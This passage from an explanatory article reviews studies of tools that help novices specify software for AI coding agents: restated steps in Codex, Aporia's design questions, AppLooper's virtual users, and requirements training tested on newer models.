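In one of their examples, a journalist has a table of astronauts. One column gives each astronaut's total hours in space, and another lists their missions, separated by commas. She types "calculate average mission length", and Codex writes code that she never sees. A new column appears with some cells left empty. Beside the table, the system shows two steps:

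1. Create a column called "Mission Length".
2. Divide the hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions.

Space Shuttle flight names begin with STS, so the code has ignored every other kind of mission. The journalist changes the second step to count the commas and add one, which gives the number of missions, then runs the request again.

She noticed the problem from the empty cells, but these appear only for astronauts who never flew on the Shuttle. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on two missions, one of them a Shuttle flight. The faulty code would therefore give him an average of 3,307 hours instead of 1,653.5. That number looks plausible, but the second step reveals the mistake.

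A separate program derives the steps from the code, so they do not depend on the language model's description of its own work. When the researchers submitted the steps as new requests, the results matched the originals about 85% of the time.

Liu and colleagues tested the system with 24 people, only three of whom had little or no programming experience. Half used the restated steps, and the other half used an interface with general advice, such as breaking the task into parts and stating the kind of result they wanted. Everyone completed all three tasks. Those with the restated steps took 33 minutes on average, compared with 28 for the others, and made slightly more attempts, but both differences could be due to chance.

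Seeing the steps mainly helped people respond to mistakes. Those who saw them were more likely to recognise a partly correct answer and build on it. For example, in a task to count how often New Orleans had won the Super Bowl, the American football championship, one participant saw at once from the steps that the code was using the host city instead of the winner. Participants also reused phrases from the steps in later requests.

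Restated steps could also reveal a constraint that the user never mentioned. If the volunteer read "Show each volunteer's name and phone number to every visitor", she would probably object. But a website involves far more code than one spreadsheet calculation, and few people would read all of it restated, so a person or program has to choose which parts to show.

### Asking about decisions before writing code

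*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental programming assistant that selects design decisions and asks the user about them. After the user enters a goal, Aporia reads the project and asks yes-or-no questions about what the software should do. It shows five questions at a time, with arguments for each answer, and the user can add comments. Aporia records every decision in a list that the user can edit, and writes tests for each one. When the user approves the plan, an agent writes the code and runs those tests.

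Fourteen people each completed one task with Aporia and another with Claude Code, with both tools using Claude Sonnet 4.6. All had at least moderate Python skills and regular experience with AI agents. They worked on a website for managing papers submitted to an academic conference. One task was to decide who could see which information about each paper, a problem much like the volunteer's. For example, Aporia asked whether to hide reviewers' identities from authors.

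Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with Claude Code. Afterwards they described their software's rules from memory, and Kasibatla and colleagues compared each description with the code. The descriptions conflicted with the code on 4.7% of the rules described after using Aporia and 12.1% after using Claude Code. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but those users could still open the papers.

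These figures measure how well people understood what their software did, not whether they had chosen the right rules. However, nine of the 14 said Aporia had raised issues they had not considered, and one thought they would otherwise have missed at least five decisions. Four found some questions irrelevant.

Aporia's participants could usually answer its questions, but they were programmers. The volunteer might need plainer questions, and she would get little from Aporia's tests because they are written in code. Even the programmers rated the tests only 3.3 out of 5 for usefulness on average, compared with 4.4 for the list of decisions.

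Seven participants began to doubt the design they had made with Claude Code when the survey asked them to describe it. The volunteer could try something similar without special software. Before reading the agent's summary, she could write down who should be able to see and change each kind of information, then ask the agent to show that the page works that way. Nobody has tested this exercise with novices, but it would at least make her think about access before release.

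### Extra checks before release

AppLooper, a multi-agent system that He and colleagues tested, focuses on the period between the first working version and release. Its 30 participants were more like the volunteer than Aporia's were. They rated their programming experience at an average of 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and each proposed their own application.

AppLooper's virtual users are agents that try the application in a browser as members of its intended audience would. The simpler system in the trial lacked these and AppLooper's other additional agents, but it had a separate evaluator, so it was a more demanding comparison than a single unchecked agent.

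Comments from virtual users can help an owner add to the specification. In one to-do application, a virtual user complained that reminders always came 15 minutes before a task was due. The owner responded by asking for a choice of 5, 15 or 30 minutes and a filter for tasks due today. The owner also gave a clear acceptance criterion, which was that a task due today must still be listed after the page reloaded.

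Twenty participants preferred the application from AppLooper, three preferred the other, and seven rated them about the same. Participants also rated the quality of AppLooper's applications higher (3.8 versus 3.2 out of 5), but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The questionnaires identified which system had the additional agents, so some participants may have favoured that system because it seemed more thorough.

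There are stronger reasons to doubt that the applications were ready. No final version from either system was recorded as meeting the readiness criteria. AppLooper stopped on 23 of its 30 applications because it reached the 20-round limit, and on the other seven because of repeated errors. The owners still judged 29 of AppLooper's 30 applications and 28 of the simpler system's 30 ready for release. No independent expert or intended user assessed the applications.

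The additional checks may also have discouraged owners from doing their own. Ten owners said that feedback from AppLooper's agents made them less inclined to try the application again themselves, compared with three for the simpler system. AppLooper also processed about 11 times as much input text as the simpler system and typically took 18 hours to reach its final version, compared with less than one hour.

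### What each kind of help could miss

The trials measured outcomes that are too different to allow a ranking of the six kinds of help. Their results suggest what each kind could add to the volunteer's specification and what she might still overlook.

| Help | When it acts | Gap it can close | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson with a template | Before the request | The request lacks an input, a result or an example | The template never prompts her to mention phone numbers |
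| Training in requirements | Before the request | She sees a requirement in an example but does not state it | No example contains the food bank's rule |
| Writing assistant | While she describes her need | She does not realise that a fact about her work matters | The assistant asks about shifts but not about privacy |
| Restated steps | After each attempt | The model misreads her request | The steps omit who can read the data |
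| Aporia | Before the agent writes code | The agent would make a decision without telling her | Aporia never asks about phone numbers |
| AppLooper | From the first working version to release | Faults appear only in use | A virtual user likes being able to see everyone's number |

Early help can prevent an agent from building on a wrong guess, but it requires people to imagine software that doesn't exist yet. They have something to react to if the help comes later, but by then the agent may have already used real records.

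Specific questions like Aporia's seem the most promising way to identify constraints, because users don't have to think of every issue themselves. This judgment is based on how the method works, since the only trial involved programmers, not novices.

### Would better models make this help unnecessary?

A better model can infer more from the same request, so some of this help may be temporary. Ma and colleagues tested this by giving their participants' unchanged prompts to o3-mini, a newer model than GPT-4o. The share of features that worked rose by 9.7 percentage points.

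The benefit of requirements training did not shrink with a newer model. With o3-mini, the trained group's overall score improved by 23 points and the tutorial group's by 2, compared with 19 and 1 with GPT-4o. The newer model followed stated requirements more faithfully, so people gained more from stating them.

Ma and colleagues also ran the prompts through a prompt optimiser, an AI tool that rewrites a prompt before another model uses it. The optimiser could add a request for a message when a game ended in a tie, a feature GPT-4o left out unless asked. A tie is a normal outcome in such games, so a good model can anticipate it. But the optimiser never added the requirement to cross out the winning cells in 51 opportunities. With the optimiser, the tutorial group's gain rose to 7.3 points, still well below the trained group's 19.1.

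Both models are now old, and the researchers chose or adapted the tasks to include unusual requirements, so the experiment may exaggerate how much current models miss. A current agent has learned more conventions and can search a project for clues. Advice such as telling the model whether an input is a number or text is probably less useful now. The objection therefore partly holds for lessons in how to phrase a request.

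It is weaker when only the user has the missing fact, because even a better agent has to ask or guess. A careful model might hide phone numbers by default, which would protect the volunteers in this example. But another food bank might want people on the same shift to be able to call each other, and hiding the numbers there would be a mistake, though a less harmful one than wrongly showing them.

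The volunteer may not have decided yet whether a full shift should have a waiting list. In that case a model can't infer her decision, but it can explain the options and ask her to choose.

Better models might ask such questions without a separate tool like Aporia. Ma and colleagues warn that constant questions would become tedious, and that a model with a strong default may not notice that anything is missing. Liu and colleagues expected in 2023 that people would give better models more complex and riskier work, so miscommunication would still matter. If they are right, the volunteer will still need to answer a few questions about her food bank, even if she needs to know little about phrasing a request.
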